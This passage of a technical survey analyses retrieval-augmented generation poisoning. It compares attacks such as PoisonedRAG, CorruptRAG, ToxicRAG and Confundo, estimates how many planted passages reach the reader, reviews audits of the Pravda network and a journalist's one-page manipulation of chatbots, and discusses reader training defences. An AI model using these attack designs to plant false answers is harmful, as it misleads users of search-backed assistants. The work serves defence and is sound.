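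Zhang and colleagues tested the opposite case, in which true passages outnumber false ones, and found that a single PoisonedRAG passage usually fails. They added five passages stating the true answer for each question, raised k from five to ten, and planted only one PoisonedRAG passage. With GPT-4o-mini as the reader, ASR fell from 69% to 14% on Natural Questions, from 83% to 1% on HotpotQA and from 69% to 17% on MS-MARCO.

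GPT-4o-mini wrote all five of the added passages, so they were repetition rather than corroboration. They worked because the reader model did not discount them for this, and coordinated poisoning exploits the same weakness. The method shows how much the number of passages supporting an answer matters, but it is of little practical use as a defence because the operator would have to know the true answer to every question an attacker might target.

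### Weak hints spread over five passages

In PoisonedRAG, every planted passage makes the full false claim. In *Micro-Collaborative Poisoning*, Pereira, Maia and Praça (2026) tested an attack that spreads the claim over five passages of about 120 words each. Only 19 to 29 words of each passage favour the false answer, and one passage supports it more openly than the others. A person who checks a single passage may find nothing obviously wrong. The attack relies on the reader seeing several passages together.

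The experiment used 100 pairs of similar questions from HotpotQA and MS-MARCO. It covered 108 configurations, combining the two datasets with three types of retriever, three values of k, three database arrangements and two readers. Pereira and colleagues used a regression to estimate how much each setting changed ASR on average, with the other settings held fixed. The table gives the five largest effects.

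| Change in the setup | Change in ASR, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| k = 5 instead of k = 2 | +7.6 |
| Graph-based retriever, which uses links between documents, instead of BM25, which matches words | −6.4 |
| Adding a second, clean database | −8.4 |
| Poisoning the second database too | +11.0 |
| gpt-oss-120b as the reader instead of Llama 4 Scout | +8.8 |

Going from k = 2 to k = 3, or from BM25 to a dense retriever (one that compares vectors), had a smaller average effect than any of these. But the effects differed greatly between some configurations. On MS-MARCO with the dense retriever, for example, going to k = 5 helped the attack considerably more than it did on average. The effects are differences in ASR, so they do not show how often the attack succeeds.

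The second clean database was a copy of the first, so it added no independent evidence, although Pereira and colleagues attribute its benefit to diverse sources. The copy gave the retriever a second version of each genuine passage, which could displace a planted passage or add support for the correct answer. When the attacker poisoned both databases, the added planted passages nearly offset the added genuine ones, leaving ASR an estimated 2.6 points higher than with a single poisoned database. One would expect this if the balance between genuine and planted passages matters more than the number of databases.

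Pereira and colleagues conclude that the attack works because weak hints accumulate in the context. Their results are consistent with this but do not establish it. All 108 configurations used five planted passages per question, so the experiments did not test whether the most open passage would have done as well alone. Raising k from 2 to 5 also increased the share of questions with at least one planted passage in the context by 14.1 points, almost twice the rise in ASR. The entire rise in ASR could therefore have come from questions that had no planted passage in the context at k = 2.

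*Influence Factors on RAG Poisoning* (2026) compares an attack that spreads hints across several passages with a direct attack, in which a planted document states the false answer outright. The type of retriever had the largest protective effect against the direct attack, whereas k (the number of passages retrieved) and the number of poisoned databases mattered more when the hints were spread out. This pattern would appear if the hints had a cumulative effect, but also if less explicit passages ranked lower, because a larger k would bring more of them into the context.

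A different experiment suggests that reader models are harder to mislead when no single passage is enough. In *Prevented is Not Protected* (2026), a "split-knowledge" attack planted information that led to the false answer only when combined with a genuine passage. Llama-3-8B gave the false answer for 27 of 311 HotpotQA questions, including 4 for which it had already done so without the attack. The attack never succeeded on a larger model under the study's strict criterion, although PoisonedRAG still worked on that model. Because the attack relied on a genuine passage, the experiment does not directly test Pereira and colleagues' five planted hints.

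### One passage that overrides the rest

Zhang and colleagues designed CorruptRAG for an attacker who can plant only one passage per question. The passage mentions the correct answer, describes it as outdated and presents the false answer as current. The attacker therefore needs to know both the correct answer and the false one that will replace it.

With one planted passage and k = 5, CorruptRAG's ASR on Natural Questions was between 85% and 97% across four GPT models, compared with 52% to 69% for one PoisonedRAG passage. It stayed about the same as k rose from 5 to 30. The largest difference appeared when Zhang and colleagues added the five true passages for each question:

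| Dataset | One PoisonedRAG passage, before → after | One CorruptRAG passage, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 69% → 14% | 95–97% → 80–81% |
| HotpotQA | 83% → 1% | 97–98% → 74% |
| MS-MARCO | 69% → 17% | 92–96% → 72–77% |

The ranges cover two versions of CorruptRAG, one of which a language model had reworded to read more naturally. A reader that counted votes would have rejected both versions nearly every time, because there was only one vote for the false answer and up to five for the true one.

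Zhang and colleagues attribute the result to language models' tendency to trust recent information. The odds calculation from the first section may explain why additional true passages help so little. A reader that believes the answer has changed expects older passages to state the previous answer, so their multiplier falls to about 1 and adding more of them barely changes the odds.

This reasoning makes sense for facts that go out of date, but the readers also applied it to facts that cannot change. GPT-4o-mini, for example, accepted a supposed update about which country hosted the first football World Cup.

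Two other attacks use a single planted document to similar effect. AuthChain, from *One Shot Dominance* (2025), is designed for questions that take several steps to answer. Its document contains a chain of evidence for the false answer, along with signs of authority. The study covered six language models but focused on factual questions and public collections such as Wikipedia. *ToxicRAG* (Lu, Li and colleagues, 2026) adds a story about why the accepted answer changed and claims that several authorities agree on the new one. The reader sees apparent corroboration, but all of it comes from one document by one author.

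Lu and colleagues compared these attacks on four open models with 4 to 8 billion parameters, planting one document per question. The table shows the lowest and highest attack success rate (ASR) among the four models.

| Attack | Natural Questions | HotpotQA | MS-MARCO |
|---|---|---|---|
| PoisonedRAG | 30–46% | 22–46% | 34–43% |
| CorruptRAG, original | 47–58% | 39–49% | 28–45% |
| CorruptRAG, reworded | 73–77% | 55–63% | 58–62% |
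| AuthChain | 80–83% | 67–70% | 53–61% |
| ToxicRAG | 86–91% | 74–80% | 61–63% |

These rates come from heavily reduced collections. For Natural Questions, Lu and colleagues kept only the 115 to 127 clean passages that the dataset lists as relevant to the 100 target questions. They then planted 100 documents, which made up almost half of the resulting collection. For HotpotQA they kept 200 clean passages, and for MS-MARCO 9,139.

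Small collections make the attacker's task easier because planted documents have few competitors for a place in the top five. On Natural Questions, the retriever returned at least one planted document for every question, though not necessarily the one written for it. In the larger MS-MARCO collection, it returned a ToxicRAG document for only 66% of questions. ToxicRAG's ASR there was 61% to 63%, so it succeeded on more than nine in ten of those questions. Its main obstacle was retrieval, which would probably be harder in the full MS-MARCO collection of 8.8 million texts.

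The reduced Natural Questions collection also had only about 1.2 relevant clean passages per question, so the planted document competed with roughly one passage supporting the true answer. The experiment therefore does not show whether AuthChain or ToxicRAG could succeed against five true passages, as CorruptRAG did. Retrieving more passages from the same collection could not settle this, because few of them would support the true answer.

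The ranking of the attacks is also uncertain. ToxicRAG beat the best competing attack by 0 to 11 points, but each figure came from a single run, and the attacks may not have been tested on the same questions. In a later test with the same default settings and Llama-3-8B as the reader, ToxicRAG's ASR on Natural Questions was 71%, compared with 88% in the main experiment. This 17-point difference is larger than any of ToxicRAG's leads over the best competing attack.

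It is unclear how much the claimed agreement among authorities contributes. Lu and colleagues varied the number of authorities from 5 to 25 and saw little change in attack success rate. They did not test a document with one authority or none, so the claim of agreement might matter a great deal or not at all. Schuster and colleagues found that a second name on one table shifted the models' preference only slightly, which suggests a modest effect. The story about why the answer changed may account for most of the attack's success, as it apparently does in CorruptRAG.

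### Which results depend on repetition

PoisonedRAG's passages do not need one another to produce a false answer when no genuine passages compete with them. In *Prevented is Not Protected*, five planted passages produced the false answer for 92 of 100 Natural Questions targets, and in 91 of those cases at least one passage was sufficient alone. This is expected because the generation condition selects passages that work alone. It is weak evidence about whether one passage would prevail against genuine ones. A single PoisonedRAG passage succeeded only about half the time among four clean passages, and at most 17% of the time after Zhang and colleagues added five true ones.

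In PoisonedRAG, additional planted passages displace genuine ones from the retrieved set and may also outweigh any that remain. The 97% result depends mainly on displacement, and discounting copies would not have restored the missing evidence. It could help when genuine passages are also present, as in the test where the attack success rate rose from 48% with one planted passage to 84% with three. But some of that rise came from the loss of genuine passages, and no experiment here separates the two effects.

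Micro-Collaborative Poisoning uses several passages by design, but without a test of one passage alone, its results do not show that repetition makes it work. CorruptRAG does not depend on repetition, because one passage prevailed even when the true answer had several times as many votes. AuthChain and ToxicRAG also succeeded with one document, though on Natural Questions they faced only about one genuine passage. Even a reader model that discounts copies perfectly would remain exposed to the last three attacks, since each plants only one document per question.

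## Estimating how many passages an attacker can place

In the main PoisonedRAG experiment, nearly all of the five planted passages reached the reader. In a real system, fewer or none may get through. An operator therefore needs to estimate two numbers for each kind of question that matters: m, the number of planted passages that reach the reader, and g, the number of genuine passages with the true answer that reach it.

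### From planted documents to planted passages

The estimate starts with who can add text to the collection. In a company, that means everyone who can write to any source the system indexes, which may include a shared wiki, customer emails and support tickets as well as official policies. On the open web, it means anyone with a website. The estimate counts only documents that answer the target question, so it excludes an attacker's pages on other subjects, however many there are.

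Planted documents then have to pass four filters:

- **Splitting.** Most systems cut documents into chunks and index each chunk separately. At least one chunk must still state the false answer.
- **Retrieval.** The retriever or search engine must include that chunk among its candidates.
- **Removal of duplicates.** Some systems drop candidates that repeat one another.
- **Reranking.** Many systems use a second model to score the candidates more carefully, and pass only the best ones to the reader.

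The average m is the number of planted documents multiplied by the share that passes each filter, and it cannot exceed k. If one document can supply several chunks, the calculation should start from the number of planted chunks instead.

g is easier to find, because an operator can measure it before any attack: run typical questions and count the retrieved passages that state the true answer, as Zhang and colleagues did for Natural Questions.

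### Poisoned passages in realistic pipelines

Many poisoning experiments skip splitting and reranking. In *When Poison Fails After Retrieval*, Nie, Li and colleagues (2026) tested three earlier attacks with and without these steps, along with CRCP, a new attack they designed to work despite them. The table gives the lowest and highest attack success rate (ASR) across six readers and three datasets.

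| Attack | Retriever only | With splitting and reranking |
|---|---|---|
| PoisonedRAG | 84–93% | 12–17% |
| RAG Paradox | 85–94% | 14–24% |
| Joint-GCG | 88–96% | 27–37% |
| CRCP | 90–96% | 89–96% |

The earlier attacks lost most of their effect, but the attack built for the full pipeline lost almost none. An operator who tests only with PoisonedRAG could therefore mistake an ordinary pipeline for a good defence, even though it stops only attackers who haven't prepared for it.

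Chunk size explains part of the loss. With 128-character chunks, the best chunk of a typical PoisonedRAG document kept only 32% of the whole document's similarity to the question. Nie and colleagues found that a chunk needed about 70% for the reranker to select it reliably, and none of the 100 documents they checked reached that level. But 128 characters is about twenty words, so almost any passage would be split. With 512-character chunks, the best chunk typically kept about 71%, just above the threshold.

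These results need confirmation. Nie and colleagues do not state how many documents they planted per question or how many chunks reached the reader, the two numbers most useful for an estimate. Their text also contradicts their data in places. For example, they write that removing one component of CRCP lowers its ASR by 19 points, but the table they cite shows a drop of 49.

In *Confundo*, Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) also found that earlier attacks did much worse on a realistic pipeline. They used chunks of 128 tokens (about 100 words), gave the reader model the top three, and planted one short text per question inside an otherwise harmless document. On questions about the Harry Potter books, with Llama-3-8B as the reader, the best earlier attack, AuthChain, had an ASR of 54%. Their own attack, Confundo, which they trained to withstand splitting into chunks, reached 88%. With several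 other readers, including Gemini 2.5 Pro, its ASR was 86% to 92%.

Users also rarely phrase a question exactly as the attacker expected. Rewording the questions reduced the earlier attacks' success by another 40–50%, but Confundo's by only 7%.

Planting more than one text per question added little to Confundo's success. One text already worked on most questions, so additional texts could not have helped much in this experiment.

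A retrieved chunk of planted text may not contain the false answer. When Hu and colleagues left out the training that prepares Confundo for splitting and rewording, the retriever still returned the planted text for 91% of questions, but ASR fell to about 60%. An estimate of m should therefore count only chunks that still state the false answer.

The two studies appear to disagree about reranking. In Hu and colleagues' test, it lowered Confundo's ASR from 88% to 78% and left AuthChain's nearly unchanged at 55%. Nie and colleagues, however, added splitting and reranking together, so splitting may have caused much of the drop they measured. The rerankers may also have been used differently. Hu and colleagues explain their result by saying that the order of the entries has little effect on the reader, which suggests that their reranker mostly reordered entries the retriever had already chosen.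 A reranker can keep planted passages out only if it selects from a longer list than the reader sees.

### Two worked estimates

In the first example, the question is about a company's refund policy, and the attacker is an employee who can edit the shared wiki but not the official policy documents. In the second, the question is about a little-known supplier, the system searches the open web for the answer, and the attacker has published pages on 20 different sites. Both systems pass ten passages to the reader. Every input in the table is an assumption, which an operator should replace with their own figures.

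| | Company collection | Open web, obscure question |
|---|---|---|
| Planted documents that answer the question | 4 | 20 |
| Share that survives splitting | 60% | 60% |
| Share that the retriever or search engine returns | 100% | 50% |
| Share left after removal of duplicates | 100% | 60% |
| Share that survives reranking | 50% | 90% |
| **Planted passages that reach the reader (m)** | **1.2** | **3.2** |
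| Genuine passages that state the true answer (g) | 3 | 1 |
| **False answer's share of the votes** | **29%** | **76%** |

The company system removes only exact copies, so an attacker can get all four wiki pages past that filter by rewording them. Reranking removes more planted passages in the company system than on the web, because official company documents compete for the same places, while hardly anything on the web except the planted passages answers the question.

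Each wiki page has a 30% chance of reaching the reader. Earlier attacks kept roughly a seventh to two-fifths of their original ASR in Nie and colleagues' full pipeline, so 30% is within that range, although ASR is only a rough stand-in for the survival of individual passages. If the attacker writes the pages to get through the pipeline and the chance rises to 90%, m rises to 3.6 and the planted passages outnumber the three genuine ones more often than not.

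An average of 1.2 is also compatible with very different risks. If the four pages pass or fail independently, all four get through less than 1% of the time, so they almost never outnumber the three genuine passages. But pages that one person wrote in one style for one question will tend to pass or fail together. In the extreme case, all four get through 30% of the time and none get through the rest of the time. The average is still 1.2, but the attacker has a majority on 30% of attempts.

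The comparison reverses for an attack such as CorruptRAG, which needs only one passage. At least one page gets through 76% of the time if the pages are independent, but 30% if they pass or fail together. An operator should therefore estimate both the chance that planted passages form a majority and the chance that at least one gets through.

On the open web, g matters more than anything else in the table. Increasing the number of genuine passages from one to three reduces the false answer's share from 76% to 52%. With no genuine passages, a single planted page is unopposed, and additional pages only raise the chance that at least one reaches the reader. Under these assumptions, that chance is 16% with one page and about 97% with 20.

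### Audits of the Pravda network

The best-documented attempt to flood the web with one side's claims is the Pravda network, a group of about 150 pro-Kremlin websites. DFRLab's *The Pravda network* puts its output at more than 3.7 million articles. These repurpose material from Russian news outlets and Telegram channels, so very little of the content is independently written.

In March 2025, NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites, published *A well-funded Moscow-based global ‘news’ network has infected Western artificial intelligence tools*, an audit of ten leading chatbots. It tested them on 15 false claims that the network had spread. For each claim, analysts asked each chatbot one neutral question, one that assumed the claim was true, and one designed to produce misinformation. Of the 450 responses, 33.6% repeated the false claim, 48.2% refuted it and 18.2% did neither.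 When asked "Why did Zelensky ban Truth Social?", six of the ten chatbots repeated the false claim that he had.

Only 56 responses linked to a Pravda article, and some of those refuted the claim. At least 95 of the 151 responses that repeated a false claim therefore contained no Pravda link, though two of the chatbots never cite sources.

In *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, published in the Harvard Kennedy School's *Misinformation Review*, Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025) disputed NewsGuard's audit. They criticised NewsGuard for not publishing its full set of prompts, for using obscure questions meant to get past safety filters, and for counting claims that the chatbots had flagged as disinformation. The last criticism is only partly fair, because NewsGuard's rules count a response as a refutation if it labels the claim misinformation, but as a repetition if it passes the claim on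 with only a warning to be careful.

Their own test used 13 questions: five from NewsGuard, three about widely debunked claims, and five matching very specific Pravda stories. They asked ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Grok each question four times from Manchester and four times from Bern, for 416 responses. Only 5% supported the false claim, and 8% cited a Pravda site.

In a broader test later that year, the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, a think tank that studies extremism and disinformation, put 15 questions about the war in Ukraine to ChatGPT, Gemini, Grok and DeepSeek in five languages (Maristany de las Casas, 2025, *Talking points*). Russian state-attributed sources appeared in 18% of the 300 responses. The rate was 11% for neutral questions, 18% for slanted ones and 24% for questions that demanded evidence for a pro-Russian view. The test measured citations, not whether the answers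 were false, and some questions practically asked for such sources.

| Audit | Responses | Repeated a false claim | Linked to Pravda |
|---|---|---|---|
| NewsGuard | 450 | 33.6% | 12% |
| Alyukov and colleagues | 416 | 5% | 8% |
| Maristany de las Casas | 300 | Not measured | Under 1% |

The first two audits differ much less in how often chatbots cited Pravda than in how often they repeated false claims. On the five questions that Alyukov and colleagues took from NewsGuard, 9% of responses cited Pravda, compared with 12% in NewsGuard's audit. Most of the gap in false-claim rates therefore probably comes from how the auditors phrased the questions and scored the answers. The audits also tested different chatbots, and all these models are now old. In an informal check in November 2025, UTS (2025) found no Pravda citations, and ChatGPT and Copilot both rejected two of NewsGuard's false claims.

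Link counts miss material that arrives indirectly. DFRLab's *Russia-linked Pravda network cited on Wikipedia, LLMs, and X* (2025) describes links to Pravda sites among Wikipedia's sources and in Community Notes, which X users attach to posts. Maristany de las Casas found ChatGPT citing an Azerbaijani site's repost of an article from the Russian state outlet RT, so blocking RT's domain would not have removed the copy.

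### Thin coverage or deliberate seeding

Alyukov and colleagues argue that chatbots cite Pravda because of data voids, topics on which reliable sources have published little or nothing. Their appendix, *References to Pravda domains by prompt type*, breaks down the 34 responses that cited the network. All 34 came from five of the 13 questions, and 28 came from Copilot. None of the 96 responses to the three questions about widely debunked claims cited Pravda. They reason that if volume alone were enough, Pravda should have appeared there too.

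The pattern fits their explanation, but the questions that drew Pravda citations concerned obscure details, and several also closely matched the content of Pravda stories. Search engines might have returned those stories because nothing better existed or because they were the closest match. The total also overstates the evidence because it includes repeated answers to the same questions. Copilot cited Pravda in all eight of its responses to each of three questions, which is closer to three observations than to 24.

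In *AI and Data Voids*, NewsGuard's Sadeghi (2025) accepts that chatbots do worst where coverage is thin. Every chatbot except DeepSeek correctly identified the Bucha massacre, which news organisations covered extensively, as a Russian atrocity, but several failed on an invented story about a Danish pilot killed in Ukraine. Sadeghi nevertheless blames false stories saturating the web, and reports that in May 2025 some chatbots had stopped citing Pravda but still repeated Russian disinformation from other sites. NewsGuard sells AI companies data on false claims, so it has a commercial interest in the threat.

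The two explanations are compatible. A data void makes g small and seeding makes m larger, and both increase the false answer's share of the votes. Reliable publishers can help when g is too small by covering neglected topics, as Alyukov and colleagues suggest, but if the problem is a large m, the system has to limit what one party can place.

None of these audits can show whether a reader gave a false answer because several passages repeated it or because it received no competing passage. An outside auditor sees the answer and its links, but not the passages the reader received. The same false answer could follow from five planted passages against two genuine ones, or from one planted passage alone. It could also come from training data, or the model could have made it up, a possibility that Alyukov and colleagues could not fully exclude.

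Citations don't reliably show which passages influenced a chatbot's answer, because the chatbot may cite a page that contradicts the answer or leave out one that influenced it. In Alyukov and colleagues' test, Gemini gave 14 of the 21 responses that supported a false claim, but it never cited Pravda. An operator can get better evidence by logging every passage the reader receives and counting how many support each answer.

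### One page on an invented subject

In *I hacked ChatGPT and Google's AI*, BBC reporter Germain describes a 2026 test in which he got both companies' products to report that he was the best hot-dog eater among technology journalists. He told Scientific American in *The BBC tech journalist who achieved hot dog eating glory* that he had posted one article, citing a contest in South Dakota, on his personal website, which gets little traffic. He did not repeat the claim on other sites. Gizmodo's *You Can ‘Hack’ ChatGPT to Become the World’s Best Anything* adds that Google's data showed no search interest in the topic, so the page had little competition.

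Germain had made up the subject, so his article was probably the only available passage that answered the question, making m 1 and g 0. The test covered one topic and gives no success rate. Because one page was enough, the test also cannot show what a second would have added. It shows that the unopposed case in the web estimate occurs in deployed products, and that an attacker can create it by choosing a question nobody else has answered.

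## Training a reader without teaching it to follow the majority

A majority of planted passages does more harm when the reader readily follows majorities. Training can weaken that tendency, but it can also strengthen it by accident. A common way to make a reader more robust is to take questions with known answers, change the answer in some of the retrieved passages, and train the reader to give the true answer anyway. If the false passages are usually outnumbered in these examples, the reader can succeed by choosing whichever answer appears in the most passages.

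### The majority shortcut

This subsection presents reasoning, not an experimental result. Suppose each training example has five answer-bearing passages. The developer falsifies each one independently with probability 0.25, and all the false passages for a question state the same wrong answer. The false answer then has the majority in about 10% of examples. A reader that always gives the majority answer is correct in the other 90% without evaluating any passage on its merits. If the probability is 0.35, the false answer has the majority in about 24% of examples, and the same reader is still correct in 76%.

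This training would also teach the reader how confident to be. If each passage is false with probability q, the odds that the larger group is right are ((1 − q)/q)^d, where d is how many more passages it has than the smaller group. This is the odds calculation from the first section, with p = 1 − q.

| Probability that a passage is false | False answer has the majority of five | Larger group is right, 3–2 split | Larger group is right, 4–1 split |
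|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 10% | 75% | 96% |
| 0.35 | 24% | 65% | 86% |
| 0.50 | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 0.75 | 90% | 25% | 4% |

An attacker who plants three of the five passages makes the majority rule fail every time. In training, a false majority came up by chance in one example out of ten, but the attacker creates one for every targeted question. If the attacker plants four of the five, a reader trained at 0.25 will be 96% confident in the false answer. Zhang and colleagues describe attacks like PoisonedRAG as effective only when the planted texts outnumber those with the correct answer. That condition is too strict for readers in general, but it would hold for a reader that has learned to choose the answer most passages support.

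Raising the falsification rate to 0.5 makes the size of a group uninformative, but at 0.75 the larger group is usually wrong. The reader would then learn to side with the smaller group, which an attacker could exploit with a single passage.

A direct test would train two otherwise identical readers, one on examples where false passages are usually outnumbered and one on examples with balanced counts, and then show both a false majority. None of the studies below made this comparison. Some indirect evidence suggests that training matters. *From Evidence to Belief* (2025) found that a language model's confidence did not reflect how unreliable its evidence was, and suggests that this is because models see mostly correct data in training. In the *RAG-Stress* tests, models trained to search for answers adopted false statements more often than general open models did. This could be because search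 training mostly rewards believing the results, but the two groups may also have differed in other ways.

Training on falsified passages can't be the only reason readers follow the majority, because general-purpose models already favor repeated claims. Wang and colleagues also found that the accuracy of various RAG systems fell as the number of false documents rose from one to three.

### A discriminator that cannot count

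In *Why So Gullible?*, Hong, Kim and colleagues (2023) trained a reader to recognise falsified passages. They used a fusion-in-decoder model, in which an encoder processes each passage separately with the question, and a decoder reads all the encoded passages at once and writes the answer. They added a discriminator, a small network that labels each encoded passage as original or falsified.

The discriminator sees one passage at a time, so it has no way to count how many others agree. The decoder sees them all, so it can still learn to follow the majority. Training minimised the sum of three losses:

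- **Answer loss.** This is the negative log-probability that the decoder assigns to the true answer.
- **Classification loss.** This penalises the discriminator for each passage it labels wrongly, averaged over the passages.
- **Contrastive loss.** This compares the discriminator's scores for the falsified passages with its scores for all the passages on the same question. It is meant to stop the more common class, original passages, from dominating what the discriminator learns.

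Because the encoder trains along with the discriminator, it learns to pass on signs of falsification to the decoder.

Hong and colleagues falsified passages by replacing the answer with a randomly chosen name, place, date or number of the same type. They could do this only in passages that contained the answer, about half of the five retrieved for each test question. Their published falsification levels of 15%, 25% and 35% are shares of all the passages, so about twice those shares of the passages containing the answer were falsified. The table gives accuracy on 1,830 test questions from Natural Questions.

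| False, of all passages | False, of answer-bearing passages | Accuracy without discriminator | Accuracy with discriminator |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 63.3% | 63.2% |
| 15% | 30% | 47.7% | 51.8% |
| 25% | 50% | 40.0% | 45.6% |
| 35% | 75% | 30.6% | 36.4% |

The falsification probabilities in training were also 30%, 50% and 75%, with a separate model for each. In the hardest setting, false passages therefore outnumbered true ones in training as well as in testing. Hong and colleagues don't state whether all the false passages for a question gave the same wrong answer, so it is unclear whether this training discouraged the reader from counting passages. If they did, the majority was usually wrong and following it would have lowered the reader's accuracy. If each false passage gave a different answer, the true one could still have been the most common. With eight answer-bearing passages,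 two could give the true answer while the other six gave six different wrong ones. The experiment therefore can't show how the method would do against a coordinated false majority.

The 5.8-point gain in the hardest setting is more impressive than it looks, because many questions had no genuine answer left in the passages. Questions had about 2.5 answer-bearing passages on average. If each passage had an independent 75% chance of being false, at least 48% of questions had only false ones. The reader could answer those questions only from memory, and its accuracy without passages was 14.7%. A reader that kept its usual 63% accuracy wherever a genuine passage remained, and scored 14.7% elsewhere, would reach roughly 40% overall.

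At the 25% level, 96% of the passages the discriminator flagged were false, but it found only 65% of the false ones. When Hong and colleagues gave the same task to GPT-3.5 without fine-tuning, it found 51% of the false passages, and only 32% of those it flagged were false, not much better than the 25% expected from guessing. Giving GPT-3.5 the discriminator's labels raised its accuracy in the hardest setting from 24.2% to 28.6%, still below the 36.8% it scored without any passages.

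Some of the discriminator's success may come from flaws in the falsified text. Swapping one name can leave a passage inconsistent, for example when a company's founder gets a new surname but his wife keeps the old one. Hong and colleagues had GPT-4 write more natural false passages, and trained a new discriminator on similar ones from GPT-3.5. On 256 Natural Questions examples at the 35% level, the gain against GPT-4's passages was 1.6 points, compared with 10.2 for simple swaps. But on TriviaQA the gain against GPT-4's passages was 12.2 points, so the method does not depend entirely on the flaws that swaps leave. An attacker's passages could be harder to detect, because the attacker can write them from scratch and test them against a public discriminator.

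Training and testing with the same share of misleading passages also favours the method. Hong and colleagues defend this by arguing that a developer can sample the web to estimate how much of it is misleading. Sampling works for honest errors, but an attacker who targets particular questions can raise the share of false passages for those questions far above the web average.

### Training a reader to ignore a repeated table

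Schuster and colleagues fine-tuned Gemma-3-4B, one of the smallest of the 13 models they had tested, to respond to a repeated table as it would if the table appeared once. Their method doesn't require true answers because it only teaches the model to ignore the repetition.

They built 1,500 examples from 12 invented entities, and used 1,275 for training and the rest to decide when to stop. Each example had two versions. In the first, two conflicting tables appeared once each, attributed to newspapers or private individuals. In the second, one of the two tables, chosen at random, appeared twice. A frozen copy of the original model served as the teacher, and a second copy, the student, learned from it by minimising

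L = 0.2 × KL(teacher on version 1 ‖ student on version 1) + 0.8 × KL(teacher on version 1 ‖ student on version 2).

KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far one set of probabilities is from another. The first term keeps the student's ordinary preferences close to the teacher's. The second penalises the student whenever repetition moves its answer away from the teacher's answer without repetition. Schuster and colleagues then trained for another 200 steps on the first term alone, to preserve more of the original preferences.

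The model can't learn to follow the majority here, because the target answer never depends on which table has more copies. The test used 361 other entities and two types of source absent from training, government bodies and social media users. The repetition effect in the results table is how many percentage points the model's preference shifted when the less trusted table was repeated.

| Conflict | Repetition effect, before → after | Preference for government without repetition, before → after |
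|---|---|---|
| Government against no source | 45.9 → 9.6 | 29.6 → 21.5 |
| Government against social media | 33.2 → 7.2 | 3.4 → 9.1 |

The repetition effect fell by 79.2% in the first case and 78.3% in the second. In the first case the model kept 72.5% of its original preference for the government source, and in the second that preference grew. The training therefore carried over to unfamiliar types of source. The results are averages over seven training runs with different entities. Each run took less than an hour on one graphics card.

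The "after" figures also include an instruction to assess the credibility of the sources, so they overstate what fine-tuning achieved by itself.

The student may also have learned to discount real agreement. After training, the influence of two users with separate tables was closer to that of two users named on one table. Some of this change is desirable, because most of the original difference came from the repeated text. But no training example included a second, independent source, so the student was never trained to give such a source more weight than a copy.

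Schuster and colleagues acknowledge that removing the exact duplicates would also have solved the problem here. They argue that duplicates are much harder to remove in a realistic collection, and that a system should not remove them without considering their sources. They do not know whether their method works in more realistic settings, and they did not test it on reworded copies.

### Training against other kinds of bad evidence

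Developers have trained readers to cope with other problems in retrieved passages, but a reader that handles those problems may still follow a false majority. *OpenDecoder* (Mo, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) trained a model to pay more attention to relevant passages. It multiplies the model's attention scores, which control how much each part of the input influences the next word, by a measure of each passage's relevance. Each training example contained ten passages: the top five search results, three lower-ranked ones and two irrelevant ones.

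With the same mix in testing, OpenDecoder's answers scored 34.2 on average for word overlap with the correct answers, compared with 32.1 for the best competing method. When all ten passages were irrelevant, the scores were 27.7 and 25.5. But Mo and colleagues did not add passages that agreed on a wrong answer in either training or testing, so the results don't show how the method handles a false majority. It might even do harm under attack, because planted passages have to resemble the question to be retrieved, so they would get high relevance scores and more of the reader's attention. Mo and colleagues note that a developer could use other scores, such as reliability or authority, which would make more sense against poisoning.

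*Regime Boundary Alignment for Evidence-Gated Question Answering* (2026) addresses readers that answer even when the search has found nothing useful. It trained readers on three versions of each question, with passages that supported the answer, conflicted, or supported no answer. Across four datasets and three families of reader, the readers learned to decline when retrieval had failed, with no significant loss of accuracy on supported questions. This training would not protect a reader whose top-k is full of planted passages, because those passages do support an answer. The matched design is still useful, since a reader that sees the same question with different evidence can't learn the right response from the question alone.

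*Finetune-RAG* (2025) trains readers to answer only from the true documents when given true and false ones together. To judge such a method, one needs to know how many passages were on each side, whether the false ones agreed, and how they differed from the true ones. If a language model wrote all the false documents and people wrote the true ones, the reader might learn to recognise the writing style instead of the falsehood.

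### What balanced counts would cost

The simplest way to keep a reader from learning to follow the majority is to balance the counts in its training data. For every example in which four passages support the true answer and one supports a false answer, the developer adds an example with the numbers reversed. The number of passages supporting an answer then does not predict whether it is true, so the reader has to rely on other evidence, such as its own knowledge, the quality of the passages or their sources.

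The drawback is that the reader also learns to ignore honest corroboration. In the first section's example, five independent passages are each right with probability 0.7, and following the majority gives the right answer 84% of the time. If a reader ignores how many passages support each answer and has no other evidence, it accepts a unanimous answer but has to guess when the passages conflict, so it is right only 58% of the time.

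The advantage reverses when an attacker plants three of the five passages and the other two are right. The majority reader is then always wrong, while the reader that ignores the counts is right half the time. Under these assumptions, ignoring the counts gives more correct answers overall only if attackers target more than about a third of all questions. If a wrong answer to a targeted question does ten times as much harm as an ordinary mistake, the threshold falls to about 5%. Real readers have other evidence, so the gap between the two would probably be smaller both with and without an attack. Fully balanced counts still look like a poor choice for a general-purpose system, though they could make sense for a narrow set of questions that attackers have a strong reason to target.

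The threshold depends on the collection. A company's policy archive and the open web have different shares of false passages, but training on one mixture gives the reader the same assumption about that share for both. *Don't Pick a Winner* (2026) makes a similar criticism of methods that learn a fixed preference between retrieved text and the model's own knowledge, and proposes letting the user set how much to trust the retrieved text.

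One of its experiments tested AdaCAD, a method that pushes a model's answer further towards the retrieved text when that text disagrees with the answer the model would give without it. On questions that the model could answer correctly on its own, AdaCAD gave a wrong answer for 70% of the misleading texts, compared with 20% for the ordinary reader. AdaCAD changes how the model selects words and involves no training on falsified passages, but a reader trained to follow the majority would have a similar fixed preference, which would fail in the same way whenever the majority was false.

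### Training on copies and independent passages together

A compromise is to teach the reader that independent passages add evidence and copies do not. The training set would contain three versions of each question:

1. One passage supports each answer.
2. The developer adds copies and rewordings of one of these passages. The target probabilities stay as they were in the first version.
3. The developer instead adds passages from independent sources to one side. The target moves towards that side by as much as the new evidence justifies.

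In the second version, the copied passage should be false as often as it is true. A reader can't tell the second and third versions apart by counting, so it has to look for signs of shared origin, such as the same unusual details or a credit to the same news agency.

Schuster and colleagues' training covers the first two versions but not the third. The closest published work may be Huang and colleagues' study, whose paired prompts distinguish a relayed report from a new observation. According to *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion*, the study trains models towards the correct Bayesian answer when the prompt states each report's origin. A deployed reader would usually have to infer where each report came from.

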